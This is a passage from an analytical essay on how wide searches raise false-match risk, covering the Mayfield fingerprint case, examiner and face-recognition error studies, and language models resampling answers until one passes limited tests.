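The FBI examiners also relied on much finer details, such as pores, the shapes of ridge edges and tiny dots between ridges. Green circled five areas of such agreement in March and cited seven details in April, after the Spanish police had disagreed. IAFIS did not use these features, so they too could have provided an independent check. But none of them corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. The two men's fingers happened to be alike in the ten minutiae, but the examiners found agreement in the finer details by matching distortions in the latent print to features in Mayfield's.

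Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appear on a print the army made by rolling Mayfield's finger across a card, but not on the flat print it took the same day or on the prints police took when he was a teenager. The agreement between pores was also weak evidence, because pores occur all along every ridge.

Green looked for usable fine detail in the latent print only after he had begun comparing it with Mayfield's. The latent print contained many specks and irregular edges, and the examiners counted some that resembled Mayfield's print and disregarded others that didn't. In effect, this was a second search, among the details of a single print. If 40 faint marks each have a one in eight chance of resembling something on the candidate's finger, about five will do so by chance. Interpol guidance suggests that an examiner who finds a similarity in a blurred area should ask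 whether a difference there would have counted.

Under the laboratory's "one discrepancy rule", a single difference that the examiner could not explain ruled out an identification. But the rule did not limit how many differences an examiner could explain, and the laboratory's standards did not specify how good an explanation had to be.

The most obvious difference was in the upper left of the latent print, where several clear details matched nothing on Mayfield's finger. Green attributed this part to a second touch, either by Mayfield or by someone else. Second touches are common on plastic bags, but they usually leave signs such as misaligned or crossing ridges. The examiners could cite only a gap in the print, and the ridges flowed consistently on either side of it. No one found a difference in pressure. If someone else had left the upper part, it would have had to line up with Mayfield's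 print by chance. When Daoud's print arrived, it matched the upper left too.

The distances between minutiae also differed. Two of the minutiae were 1.52 millimetres apart on the latent print and 1.09 millimetres apart on Mayfield's. Green attributed such differences to the finger slipping or twisting on the bag. But the consultants did not think that slipping or twisting could explain why, along roughly the same direction, one pair of minutiae was farther apart on the latent print than on Mayfield's and another pair was closer together.

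The inspector general judged that each explanation might have been plausible but that the identification needed too many of them. If an identification depends on five independent explanations, each 80 per cent likely to be correct, the chance that all five are correct is about 33 per cent. An examiner who considers each difference separately may find nothing alarming, even though the identification as a whole is more likely wrong than right.

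The consultants who found the differences telling already knew that Mayfield was not the source. The FBI examiners had kept no record of what they noticed in March, and their memories were vague. They still had trouble with the comparison in late May, when they also had Daoud's print. They saw some differences between the latent print and Daoud's, and at least one place where the latent print seemed closer to Mayfield's. According to Wieners, a colleague argued for declaring the print of no value partly because he could "make it work" with either man. The consultants, however, said that identifying Daoud was not difficult.

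### Why four examiners agreed

Three FBI examiners and the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, identified the print as Mayfield's, but their errors were not independent. They all looked at the same two prints, which were misleading in the same way, and everyone after Green knew that the FBI had already made an identification. If their errors had been independent, and each of them wrongly accepted one near miss in a hundred, all four would accept the same one only once in 100 million cases.

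Massey did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. But he knew that Green had made an identification. Investigators could not find out what had persuaded Massey, because he later declined to be interviewed and FBI procedure had required him to write only "verified" with his signature and the date. The FBI has since promised blind verification.

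Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review, which was not a full examination. He also told investigators that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The lack of disagreements may mean that examiners were careful because they knew a colleague would check their work, or that verifiers were too ready to agree.

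Two other FBI examiners looked at the prints without being asked for a formal decision and noticed differences. One decided the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. The other was concerned about the upper left of the print and thought he might have mentioned some of his doubts to Green in passing.

Moses did not work for the FBI. Mayfield's lawyers chose him from three names that the FBI Laboratory had recommended. He told the court that the comparison was "quite difficult" but that 16 minutiae corresponded. He later explained that eight of them had moved him towards the FBI's conclusion, because he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing eight. He added that many American laboratories informally treated eight as enough.

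That rule of thumb may have worked well for the comparisons examiners based it on. Suppose, using invented figures, that one wrong pair of prints in 10 million shares eight minutiae closely enough to mislead an examiner. Someone who compares 100,000 wrong pairs over a career has a 1 per cent chance of seeing such a pair, but a search through 47 million wrong prints would find about five. An examiner could therefore remember every past case correctly and still be badly wrong about the best candidate from a large search. Moses worked in the San Francisco police crime laboratory from 1971 to 1998, and IAFIS came into service in 1999, although he may have worked with smaller systems.

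The Spanish examiners saw much the same similarities and did not identify Mayfield, so the resemblance did not make the error inevitable. After the meeting in April, their laboratory's director had three teams examine the prints again. The teams found seven characteristics that appeared to match but also differences they could not reconcile. They rejected the idea of a second touch because the pressure was the same across the print. The Spanish examiners had no identification of their own to defend, and they already found it odd that an American's print should turn up when the other suspects were Moroccans living locally.

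### Two official explanations

In its *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* of 24 May 2004, the FBI apologised to Mayfield and blamed the misidentification on an image of substandard quality. Both official reviews rejected that explanation because the image was detailed enough for examiners to have avoided the mistake.

At the FBI's request, an international panel of seven fingerprint experts met for two days in June 2004 to review the error. The laboratory published a synopsis of their findings, *Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case* (Stacey, 2005). The panel put most of the blame on procedure and bias. It thought that Green had not analysed the latent print fully before the search, that the power of the IAFIS match and the pressure of a high-profile case then led him to expect an identification, and that his conclusion influenced the examiners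 who followed.

The inspector general listed the unusual similarity of the prints first among the causes, followed by circular reasoning, misplaced reliance on fine detail, inadequate explanations for differences, failure to notice how poor the similarities were, and failure to re-examine the print properly after the Spanish report. The panel had not been allowed to take the images away and had met before the FBI officially accepted that the print was Daoud's. The inspector general's investigators had more time than the panel, interviewed more people and could compare the charts that FBI examiners made for each man.

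The inspector general doubted that pressure caused the error because Green had also searched for the sources of at least seven other prints from the same investigation, under the same pressure, and had identified nobody. None of those searches produced a candidate like Mayfield. This is good evidence that pressure alone was not enough, but it may still have mattered once a very close candidate appeared. The inspector general accepted that fear of missing a terrorist could sway an examiner in a close case.

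The same limits apply to the inspector general's view that excessive faith in IAFIS played no part. Green had rejected the candidates on other lists, and all three FBI examiners knew that most searches end without an identification. They clearly did not accept every candidate the computer returned, but a person can reject dozens of weak candidates and still trust a strong one more because it came from a powerful system.

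The inspector general also found too little evidence to blame verification, partly because Moses agreed with the FBI's identification despite having no colleagues there to please. His agreement makes pressure from within the laboratory a less likely explanation, but it is little help in judging the effect of knowing someone else's answer, because Moses knew the FBI's.

The two reviews mostly explain different steps. Similarity explains why Mayfield, rather than another of the 20 people on the list, became a serious candidate. The reinterpreted minutiae, the selective use of pores and the excuses for differences help explain why he then became what Green called a "100% identification". The case is good evidence for premise 3, that features that raise a computer's score can also mislead a person. It also suggests, as premise 4 assumes, that the examiners did not raise their standard for a search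 of this size, though nobody recorded what standard they would have applied to a suspect from an ordinary investigation.

### One expert's count of errors

Ken Smith, a member of the panel, was a fingerprint examiner for the US Postal Inspection Service. For 14 years he had served on a board of the International Association for Identification that investigated complaints of wrong identifications by examiners it had certified. He told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in that time, mostly by local police, and that all but one involved candidates from computer searches.

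That is about 96 or 97 per cent of the errors, but judging how risky computer searches are also requires knowing what share of all identifications came from them. If half did, an identification from a search was 24 to 29 times as likely to be wrong as any other. If 90 per cent did, it was about three times as likely. If 96 or 97 per cent did, searches carried no extra risk.

FBI figures provide weak evidence about the missing number. The laboratory made about 1,200 identifications from IAFIS searches between 1999 and the inspector general's review, while Wieners's unit, one of three, made thousands of identifications of all kinds from 2001. Computer searches therefore seem to have produced a minority of the FBI's identifications. If the same was true of the local police forces that Smith had in mind, searches were much riskier. But local forces may have relied on computers more than the FBI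 did.

Smith was also recalling only the errors that came to light. When detectives already suspect someone, a false fingerprint match fits the rest of their case and may go unnoticed. A search can turn up a person with no apparent connection to the crime, which gives investigators or others a reason to question the match. Errors from searches may therefore be easier to discover, which would make them look more common than they are.

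Even a reliable count would not separate the two ways in which searches can cause errors. Detectives usually have some reason to suspect the person whose prints they submit, whereas a database may not include the guilty person. A larger share of identifications from database searches could therefore be wrong even if the wrong candidates were no more convincing than other people's prints. To find out whether close wrong candidates are harder to reject, researchers have to show examiners pairs of prints whose sources are known and vary how similar the non-matching prints are.

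## How often people accept near misses

After the Mayfield error, an FBI committee recommended testing how accurately examiners judge prints. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large test, in which examiners accepted about one in 700 wrong candidates. In a later Chinese test, more than a quarter of the answers on one pair of prints were false positives.

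### Two tests with candidates from FBI searches

Ulery and colleagues had 169 practising examiners each judge about 100 pairs of fingerprints from a pool of 744 pairs. In 224 of the pairs, the latent print and the exemplar came from different people. The researchers took these pairs from difficult results of searches of IAFIS, which by then covered 58 million people. For each pair, the examiner decided whether the latent print was clear enough to use and then chose between identification, exclusion and "inconclusive".

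The examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, or 0.1 per cent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of the true matches, and 85 per cent of the examiners did so at least once. This imbalance arises partly because examiners regard a false identification as the more serious error.

Close resemblance probably did not cause most of the six false positives. If it had, the same pair should have misled several people, but no two examiners made the same error, and a large majority correctly excluded five of the six pairs. Four of the five latent prints involved came from galvanised metal, where processing often made ridges appear light instead of dark. These examiners may have misread a confusing image.

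*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, a later study by Hicklin and colleagues, repeated the 2011 test with the FBI's newer search system and found no increase in false identifications. According to the draft instructions, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, the database had grown from about 58 million people to 128 million and the matching algorithm had improved significantly. The study therefore tested both changes together.

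The false positive rates of 0.1 per cent in 2011 and 0.2 per cent in the later study were calculated differently. The later rate is a share of all responses to wrong pairs, including those in which the examiner judged a print unusable, but Ulery and colleagues left such responses out. Including them would make the 2011 rate about 0.11 per cent. For the later study, To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to wrong pairs, and *Episode 282* (2025), a podcast about the study, gives 23 false positives, 13 of them by one participant. The rate therefore rose from about 0.11 to 0.20 per cent, but without that participant it would have fallen to about 0.09 per cent.

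This result counts against the idea that larger databases and better algorithms have made examiners much more likely to accept wrong candidates, but it is little evidence for or against a small effect of database size. In the bell-curve model, going from 580 million fingers to 1.28 billion raises the expected score of the best wrong candidate by only about 0.13 standard deviations. With ρ at 0.5, a verifier who had accepted 0.1 per cent of such candidates would now accept about 0.13 per cent, which would add three errors in 11,394 responses. The improved algorithm is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because the researchers expected it to return wrong candidates that were much more similar.

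### Pairs that misled many examiners

*Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) reports how examiners at 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies judged two near misses in a mandatory online proficiency test. In each pair of prints, eight minutiae agreed and a further point did not. False identifications made up 17 of 107 answers on one pair (15.9 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 9.5 to 24.2) and 27 of 96 on the other (28.1 per cent, 19.4 to 38.2).

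Each agency answered under its own account, so a single careless examiner cannot have produced most of these errors. Written comments suggest that the examiners who erred often saw no important difference between the prints. Fewer noticed differences but dismissed them as artefacts, much as the FBI's examiners did with Mayfield's print.

Other researchers had already used the pair with the 15.9 per cent rate. Eldridge and colleagues recount that it misled 11 of 124 examiners (about 9 per cent) in a 2013 study by Neumann and colleagues and 3 of 29 (about 10 per cent) in another test. The consistency across the three groups suggests that the pair itself was hard, whatever the test conditions. Because Koehler and Liu used at least one pair that had already misled examiners, their rates do not describe a typical search result.

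Some tests gave rates in between. Eldridge and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Langenburg and colleagues in which 158 experts judged five near misses from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images and had a false positive rate of 2.2 per cent. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a study of palm prints in which 226 examiners had a rate of 0.7 per cent. The Miami-Dade police reported a rate of about 3.0 per cent from their own research in 2014, but *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* (Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann, 2018) notes that others read the same study as allowing a rate as high as 1 in 18.

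| Who took the test | Wrong pairs | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 169 examiners (2011) | 224, from difficult IAFIS results | 0.1% |
| 156 examiners (2025) | 151, from the FBI's newer system | 0.2% |
| 158 experts (2012) | 5 near misses from a large search | 2.2% |
| 124 examiners (2013) | 1 near miss | 8.9% |
| Chinese agencies, 107 answers | The same near miss | 15.9% |
| Chinese agencies, 96 answers | Another near miss | 28.1% |

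### Why the rates differ so much

The difficulty of the pairs probably explains most of the gap. In the test by Hicklin and colleagues, about 75 examiners saw each wrong pair, and no pair misled more than one of them. A pair as misleading as the harder one in China would have misled about 21 of them, so the FBI's newer system supplied no pair that misleading among the 151 in the test.

Such pairs could matter even if they are rare. Suppose that one search in 200 (an invented frequency) turns up a wrong candidate that 22 per cent of examiners would accept, the combined rate in Koehler and Liu's test. Those candidates alone would produce an average false acceptance rate of 0.11 per cent. A random sample of 151 wrong pairs would have about a 47 per cent chance of containing none of them. The average rate can therefore be near 0.1 per cent even when the rate on the worst pairs is above 20 per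 cent. A wider search might change how often an examiner meets one of these pairs.

The false positive rate also depends on how inconclusive answers are treated. Leaving out every response in which an examiner in the later FBI test reached no conclusion raises the rate only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Discouraging such answers can have a much larger effect, because examiners then have to decide whether doubtful pairs match. Percentages published by Ulery and colleagues imply that their examiners called about 120 comparisons of wrong pairs "inconclusive with corresponding features", roughly 20 times as many as they called identifications. If they had declared a third of these a match instead, the false positive rate would have been about 1.1 per cent. Koehler and Liu's instructions discouraged inconclusive answers, in keeping with Chinese casework.

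Yet removing the "inconclusive" option does not always lead to many false positives. Eldridge and colleagues removed it in their own experiment, which used near misses from real AFIS searches, and cropped the latent prints to hide obvious differences. Between 40 and 47 examiners judged each pair, and they made very few false identifications. But the examiners knew that the study was about near misses, and the researchers think this put them on guard. If so, examiners can raise their standard when they expect a misleading candidate, whereas premise 4 assumes that they don't.

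Incentives also differed. Most participants in the 2011 test were volunteers, and the researchers promised them anonymity. The FBI's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* describes the same arrangement for the later test, with no penalty for not taking part. Examiners who doubt their ability may be less likely to volunteer, which would make the measured rates too low. Koehler and Liu's test avoided that problem because it was compulsory. But anonymous volunteers have less to lose from a mistake than an examiner whose work may go to court, and people may behave differently when they know they are taking a test than when they are doing casework.

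An average can hide large differences between examiners. The participant who made 13 false identifications in the later FBI test judged about 80 wrong pairs, so their error rate on those pairs was about 16 per cent, as high as the rate on the easier of the two Chinese pairs. A high rate can therefore come from a poor examiner judging ordinary pairs or from many competent examiners judging a very misleading pair, and only the second case fits the argument about wide searches.

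### List position and the frequency of matches

The casework experiment by Dror and colleagues left open whether false identifications clustered at the top of the list because examiners trusted the ranking or because those candidates looked most similar. Dror and Wertheim (2011) report in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* that the researchers in that experiment moved the matching print to the very top of the list, near the top, near the bottom or to the very bottom. Examiners' decisions about the same print varied with its position, especially when they spent little time on the comparison, but its score had no effect.

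A candidate's position can therefore influence examiners even when its resemblance stays the same. Examiners may have learned from experience that most matches appear first. Dror and Wertheim also observed that examiners had no guidelines on whether to change their decision threshold when candidates came from an AFIS.

Other experiments varied how often matches occurred. Growns and Kukucka, in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, had 287 people each judge 100 pairs of fingerprints and found that the frequency of matches affected both missed matches and false alarms. Dunn, Helm and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, report that people who saw more matching than non-matching pairs were more likely to call a non-matching pair a match.

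This partly counts against the thesis. Most candidates on an AFIS list are wrong, so examiners who work through many lists should become more willing to reject candidates and therefore miss more true matches. The top position may be an exception, since matches are much more common there. If examiners adjust to each position separately, they could become too strict about the bottom of the list and too lenient about the top, where the closest near misses also appear. These experiments did not test this.

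The two FBI tests are also harder to compare because true matches were rarer in the later one. In 2011 each examiner judged an average of 69 true matches and 33 wrong pairs. In the later test the intended numbers were 20 and 80. If experts respond to match frequency as trainees and novices do, the later group should have been less willing to identify anyone, which could have hidden the effect of more similar wrong candidates. But they should also have missed more true matches, and false exclusions instead fell from 7.5 per cent of comparisons to about 5 per cent. Any effect of match frequency was therefore probably modest, unless the later true matches were easier.

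### Reviewing lists of faces

People who review face recognition results make far more errors than fingerprint examiners do. In a 2015 study, White and colleagues used candidate lists from a program that searched passport photographs. One of the researchers later wrote in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (Route Fifty, 2018) that the average person got half of the decisions wrong and chose the wrong person 40 per cent of the time. Professional face examiners did better. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that their correct detection rate was about 70 per cent when they saw the eight closest photographs from a gallery of over a million.

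Argueta and colleagues also summarise a study by Clothier and colleagues that compared older and newer face recognition programs. The newer programs were more accurate, but the wrong faces on their lists were easier to mistake for the right one. With the newer programs, examiners chose the right person less often when that person was on the list, and correctly rejected the whole list less often when the person was absent. Hicklin and colleagues looked for this effect in fingerprints and did not find it.

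The number of candidates on the list matters separately from their similarity. Heyer and colleagues (whose work Argueta and colleagues also describe) gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. Longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct choices. A better algorithm can help by making a short list sufficient. *Next Generation Identification system* reports that when the FBI tested its newer fingerprint system, better matching reduced the number of candidates that examiners compared in each search.

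The clearest evidence for premise 3 comes from Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*. Using four commercial face recognition programs of similar accuracy, they made nearly nine million comparisons among photographs of about 2,000 people. For each program, they selected wrong pairs in three ranges of similarity. The lowest range lay between the thresholds that one wrong pair in 1,000 and one in 10,000 would pass, and the highest lay between the thresholds for one in 100,000 and one in a million.

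Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs of photographs, nine of different people and three of the same person, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They caught some of the programs' false matches, but fewer of those that had passed stricter thresholds. The volunteers never saw the programs' decisions, so trust in the programs cannot explain this. Pairs that the programs scored as more similar also looked more alike to people.

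In practice, trust in an earlier identity decision may add to the problem. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), an experiment with 376 volunteers, examined how such a decision biases people's own ratings of how similar two faces are. The volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues had no earlier decision to consider.

Their result also points to a drawback of making the threshold stricter as N grows, the usual remedy for large databases. Fewer wrong candidates get through, but a person is less likely to catch each one that does. The reviewers' performance also varied by program, even though the four programs had comparable accuracy. In the model's terms, some programs may have a lower ρ with human judgement than others. The experiment used only three wrong pairs per range for each program, chosen near the top of the range, so a few unusual faces could have influenced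 these differences.

### Wrongful arrests after face searches

When police use face recognition in an investigation, a program typically ranks photographs by their similarity to an image from a surveillance camera, and an examiner may choose one of the candidates. Police then put that person's photograph in a lineup with photographs of five people they know to be innocent. If a witness picks the candidate, police may make an arrest. Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a witness picked them from such a lineup.

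In the Robert Williams case, the Michigan State Police's candidate list contained 243 photographs, and the examiner chose Williams's, which was ranked ninth. The program had rated eight other faces as closer, so the examiner did not simply accept the top result. The examiner's choice was a false positive, though we can't tell from the ranking alone how closely Williams resembled the person in the video.

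Police arrested Porcha Woodruff despite a discrepancy that had nothing to do with her face. A search had returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then used an old driving licence photograph in the lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim selected it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention pregnancy. A resemblance between faces can explain why the victim picked her, but not why police went ahead with the arrest. The charges were later dropped.

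In many of the known cases, the witness's choice seems to have been the only evidence behind the arrest. Police may have treated it as confirmation of the search, but the two were not independent, because the program selected the suspect for resembling the culprit and the witness then judged the same resemblance. Checking where the suspect was at the time would have been more independent. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 prohibits police from holding a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

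These arrests show that both failures occur, but not how often, because a list of known errors leaves out the wrong candidates whom examiners, witnesses or detectives rejected.

### An experiment on database size

Argueta and colleagues came closest to testing whether a wider search leads people to accept more wrong candidates. Participants studied photographs of a person and then looked for that person in a lineup of six. For lineups without the right person, the researchers used the same program to search collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police photographs, and took the most similar wrong face from each. They placed each of these faces among the same five others. Participants were more likely to pick the similar face when it came from a larger collection, and they were more confident when they did.

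Participants may also have chosen the suspect partly because the other five faces in the lineup looked much less like the culprit. Those five ranked 21st to 25th in similarity among the available candidates in the collection of 5,000. The best face from 500 photographs would typically rank about tenth in a collection of that size, so it already resembled the culprit more than the other five did, and larger collections widened the gap. A fingerprint examiner who compares one candidate with a latent print has no weaker candidates to contrast it with. The participants also worked from memory, and each saw only six lineups. The largest collection came from a later release of the photographs, so the collections differed slightly in more than size.

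The missing experiment would vary only database size and measure how often people comparing the images side by side accept a false match. Researchers could search for the same latent prints in a small database and in larger ones that include it, using one algorithm and leaving out the true sources. They could then give the top candidates, mixed with a constant share of true matches, to examiners who don't know which database each candidate came from. Telling a separate group the database size would show whether examiners adjust their standard, contrary to premise 4.

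Such an experiment would have to be large, because trained fingerprint examiners make so few false identifications. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, researchers would need about 23,500 comparisons of wrong pairs for each database size, twice as many as Hicklin and colleagues collected in total. They would need still more if a few examiners made most of the errors. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.13 per cent would take about 200,000 comparisons for each size. An experiment on face recognition lists could be much smaller. If untrained reviewers chose a wrong person 40 per cent of the time with a small gallery and 50 per cent with a large one, about 400 decisions for each gallery size would be enough.

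## Generating answers until one passes a check

A language model can keep writing new answers to a problem until one passes an automatic check, whereas a fingerprint search covers prints already on file. This method, called resampling, is common in programming, where the check is usually a set of unit tests. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The tests are the verifier, and the search breadth N is the number of attempts the model may make.

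Tests rarely cover every input. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a task to write a program that picks out the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

When a search stops at the first answer that passes, allowing more attempts can increase the share of passing answers that are wrong, because more of the passing answers then come from harder problems. This can happen even though the search does not pick out the most convincing wrong answer.

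### The ceiling on a single problem

Let α be the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct, and let ε be the check's false acceptance rate, the chance that a wrong answer passes. Suppose that correct answers always pass. An attempt then passes with probability α + (1 − α)ε, and by Bayes' rule the chance that a passing answer is correct is

α / (α + (1 − α)ε).

This formula does not include the number of attempts because each attempt is an independent draw from the same model. With α at 1 per cent and ε at 2 per cent, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 correct answers and 198 wrong ones that pass. The first answer to pass is therefore correct about 34 per cent of the time, whether it comes on the first attempt or the five hundredth.

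*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of ending up with a correct answer is the chance that a passing answer is correct, multiplied by the chance that at least one of the N attempts passes. More attempts raise only the second factor. In the example, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is 1 per cent with one attempt, 9 per cent with up to ten and 32 per cent with up to 100, and it can never exceed 34 per cent. The chance of ending up with a wrong answer also rises with more attempts, towards 66 per cent.

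Once an answer has passed, further attempts at the same problem are wasted unless there is a better way to choose among passing answers. In Iyengar's simulations on programming contest problems, stopping at the first pass used 5 to 25 per cent less of the computing budget and solved about as many problems.

A check can also reject correct answers. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that false positives limit accuracy, while false negatives only slow the search. If a check never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half the correct ones, the model needs about twice as many attempts, but its chance of success still approaches 100 per cent. The proof considers each kind of error separately. When a check makes both, false negatives also lower the maximum accuracy, because fewer of the answers that pass are correct. In the example, rejecting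 half the correct answers would lower it from 34 to 20 per cent.

Raising the ceiling requires a check that better separates correct answers from wrong ones, and repeating the same kind of check may not provide one. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to a set of maths problems. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine from randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and overall success hardly changed. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the extra verdicts raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

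### Problems that need many attempts

On a given problem, the number of attempts doesn't affect how likely a passing answer is to be wrong. But when problems vary in difficulty, needing more attempts suggests that the problem is harder. If a problem is easy for the model, one of its first few answers will usually pass. If nine answers have failed, the problem is probably hard for the model, so correct answers are rare and a larger share of the answers that pass are wrong.

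If a check is equally strict on two problems, with ε at 2 per cent for both, the share of passing answers that are wrong still depends on α. If α is 50 per cent, 100 attempts produce about 50 correct answers and one wrong answer that passes, so about 2 per cent of passing answers are wrong. If α is 1 per cent, about 66 per cent of passing answers are wrong.

Now suppose that half of all problems are easy and half are hard, and that nobody can tell which are which in advance. An attempt fails 49 per cent of the time on an easy problem and about 97 per cent of the time on a hard one, so each failure nearly doubles the odds that the problem is hard. After nine failures, those odds are about 470 to 1. The first answer to pass is wrong 5.5 per cent of the time if it comes on the first attempt, 32 per cent if it comes on the fifth, and 64 per cent if it comes on the tenth. A user who sees only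 the passing answer cannot tell which attempt produced it.

The next table shows what happens across all the problems in this example when the model may make more attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Problems with a correct answer | Problems with a wrong answer that passed | Problems with no answer | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 1.5% | 73.0% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 9.7% | 37.0% | 15% |
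| 100 | 65.0% | 32.6% | 2.4% | 33% |
| No limit | 65.8% | 34.2% | 0% | 34% |

The wider search solves many more problems, but its answers are less likely to be correct. Going from ten attempts to 100 adds about twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. Each wrong answer still has a 2 per cent chance of passing, so the effect doesn't depend on shared error or on a person who is easily misled.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if α is equally likely to take any value and ε is fixed, an answer that first passes on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong. In their simpler estimate, the wrong share approaches 100 per cent as the number of attempts grows, which would require problems that the model almost never solves. In the example above, the share levels off at 66 per cent because even the hard problems have a 1 per cent success rate.

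Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was right on 27 per cent of its attempts, averaged across 128 maths problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96 per cent of them. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

The assumption that ε is the same for every problem is more doubtful. The wrong share will rise faster than in the example if the check is more lenient on hard problems, and more slowly if the check is more lenient on easy ones. Iyengar found the second pattern in a language model that judged software repairs.

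### Programs that pass limited tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on two sets of short programming tasks. They used the tasks' original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the standard for correctness. For most models, they had 200 programs per task on the first set and 50 on the second. A program that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones counted as a false positive. Some false positives were debatable because a task might not say, for example, whether a program given an empty list should return an empty list or an error.

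Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. For some models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a first attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. Those models could not have matched GPT-4o by generating programs until one passed the original tests, however many attempts they made.

The researchers' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, another small Meta model, resemble the invented example. They classed 58 per cent of the tasks as easy for it and the rest as hard. It was right 87 per cent of the time on the easy tasks and 13 per cent on the hard ones. About a quarter of its wrong programs passed the original tests. By Bayes' rule, about 4 per cent of its passing programs would be wrong on the easy tasks and about 63 per cent on the hard ones.

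Iyengar reanalysed the data and found that wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests only 1.5 per cent of the time, while wrong programs by GPT-4o passed 31 per cent of the time. This need not contradict the result for weaker models, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, and the earlier result concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the weak model is right on 10 per cent of attempts and the strong one on 90 per cent, about 12 per cent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against about 3 per cent of the strong model's. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are near misses that limited tests cannot catch.

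Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a false positive does harm, for example by putting a bug into working software. They gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a false positive a penalty between 0 and 8, and they assumed computing was free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the share of wrong answers rose more gradually, and at low penalties the best number of attempts was much higher. The researchers could not explain the difference.

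The two-problem example shows why the best limit on attempts is often so low. Each attempt at a hard problem has a 1 per cent chance of producing a correct answer and a 1.98 per cent chance of producing a wrong one that passes. These attempts do more harm than good on average if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a correct one. The first few attempts are still worthwhile because the problem may be easy. The best limit is six attempts if the harm equals the benefit, and three if the harm is four times the benefit.

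A person who reads the code may notice things that the tests do not measure. Stroebl and colleagues told models to follow rules about names, line length and comments, and found that incorrect programs that passed the tests broke these rules more often than correct programs did. Untidy code is weak evidence of a bug, but a wrong program that passes the tests may still look bad to a reviewer.

Limited tests remain a problem with much stronger models. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repair 500 real faults in published software. Its repairs passed the hidden tests for 85.0 per cent of the faults. Automated auditors then looked for inputs on which a passing repair behaved differently from the official one. They rejected nearly a third of the passing repairs, leaving 58.2 per cent of the original 500.

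Some of the rejected repairs may have been acceptable, because an official repair can include choices that the fault report doesn't specify. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the tests for the same 500 faults, found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the official repair. Earlier audits found fewer errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which, on average, 7.8 per cent of three systems' passing repairs were wrong. These figures depend on the systems and on how thoroughly the auditors checked.

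*SWE-ABS* also examined 100 repairs that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete, typically because they handled the main case but missed unusual ones. A human reviewer may also accept an incomplete repair after trying only the main case and seeing it work.

### Experts re-examine answers that passed

Rao and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether late passes are less reliable. They had Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, write up to eight answers to each maths problem. An automatic check passed any answer whose final result matched the reference solution. The researchers then sorted the problems into three bands by how soon a passing answer appeared.

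In the first band, one of the first two answers passed and the other failed. In the second, the first two failed but the third or fourth passed. In the third, the first four failed and at least one of the next four passed. Three people with doctorates in mathematics re-examined 100 passing answers from each band without knowing which band an answer came from. Two language models judged 1,000 passing answers from each band.

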